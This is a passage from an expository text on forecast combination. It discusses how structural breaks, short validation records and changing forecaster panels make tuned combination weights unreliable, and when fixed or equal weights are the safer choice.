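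Cross-validation in time order can detect that some forecasters' advantages fade, if the past data contain enough examples. Data from a calm period contain none, so tuning on them chooses too little shrinkage for a break that follows. The US COVID-19 hub retuned its weights every week, but its case forecasts still suffered when the best forecaster in one phase became the worst in the next.

In 1987, Diebold and Pauly proposed responding to structural change by giving recent errors more weight in combination regressions. This lets the weights adapt but discards evidence. If each quarter counts 10% less than the one after it, even an infinitely long record provides only as much information as about 19 equally weighted observations. That is below the break-even point of 22 in the running example, so under stable conditions the discounted regression would never match the accuracy of equal weights.

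### Short records and changing panels

Short validation periods make the choice of penalty unreliable. For each quarter of the US survey, Su and colleagues chose λ using eight validation quarters. In the running example, equal weights would score better than the true best weights over eight quarters nearly 40% of the time. The more penalty settings a user compares, the more likely it is that the best score is due to luck. Tuning one penalty on several tasks would provide more data, although tasks affected by the same shocks add less information than the same number of independent tasks.

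Forecasters who enter and leave make this worse, because each has a shorter record than the survey. Suppose two equally accurate forecasters have independent errors and eight quarters of data each. Weights inversely proportional to their estimated variances should be equal, but in 10% of samples the first forecaster's weight would fall outside 0.23 to 0.77. With four quarters each, that range widens to 0.14 to 0.86.

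The user must also fill gaps in the data. During validation, Su and colleagues replace a missing forecast with the average of those available, and they give a forecaster with no record in the window the average precision of the others. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the forecasters look more alike than they are, so the λ that worked best on the partly filled-in panel may not suit the real one.

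This may help explain why past performance was a better guide in the sales competition, where the same teams forecast every day. Weights based only on past errors mostly beat the simple average in that competition, but were less accurate than it in eight of nine comparisons in the survey. Su and colleagues suggest the changing panel as the reason, though changes in skill among the forecasters who stayed would have the same effect.

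A fixed rule is therefore safer when the validation record covers only one or two distinct episodes, when there are many forecasters with only a few past errors each, or when the user is comparing dozens of settings. A fixed rule can use unequal weights. In the running example, half and half loses less than equal weights as long as the better forecaster keeps at least a third of its old advantage. Equal weights are better when a reversal in the forecasters' ranking is a serious possibility, as it was for COVID-19 cases.
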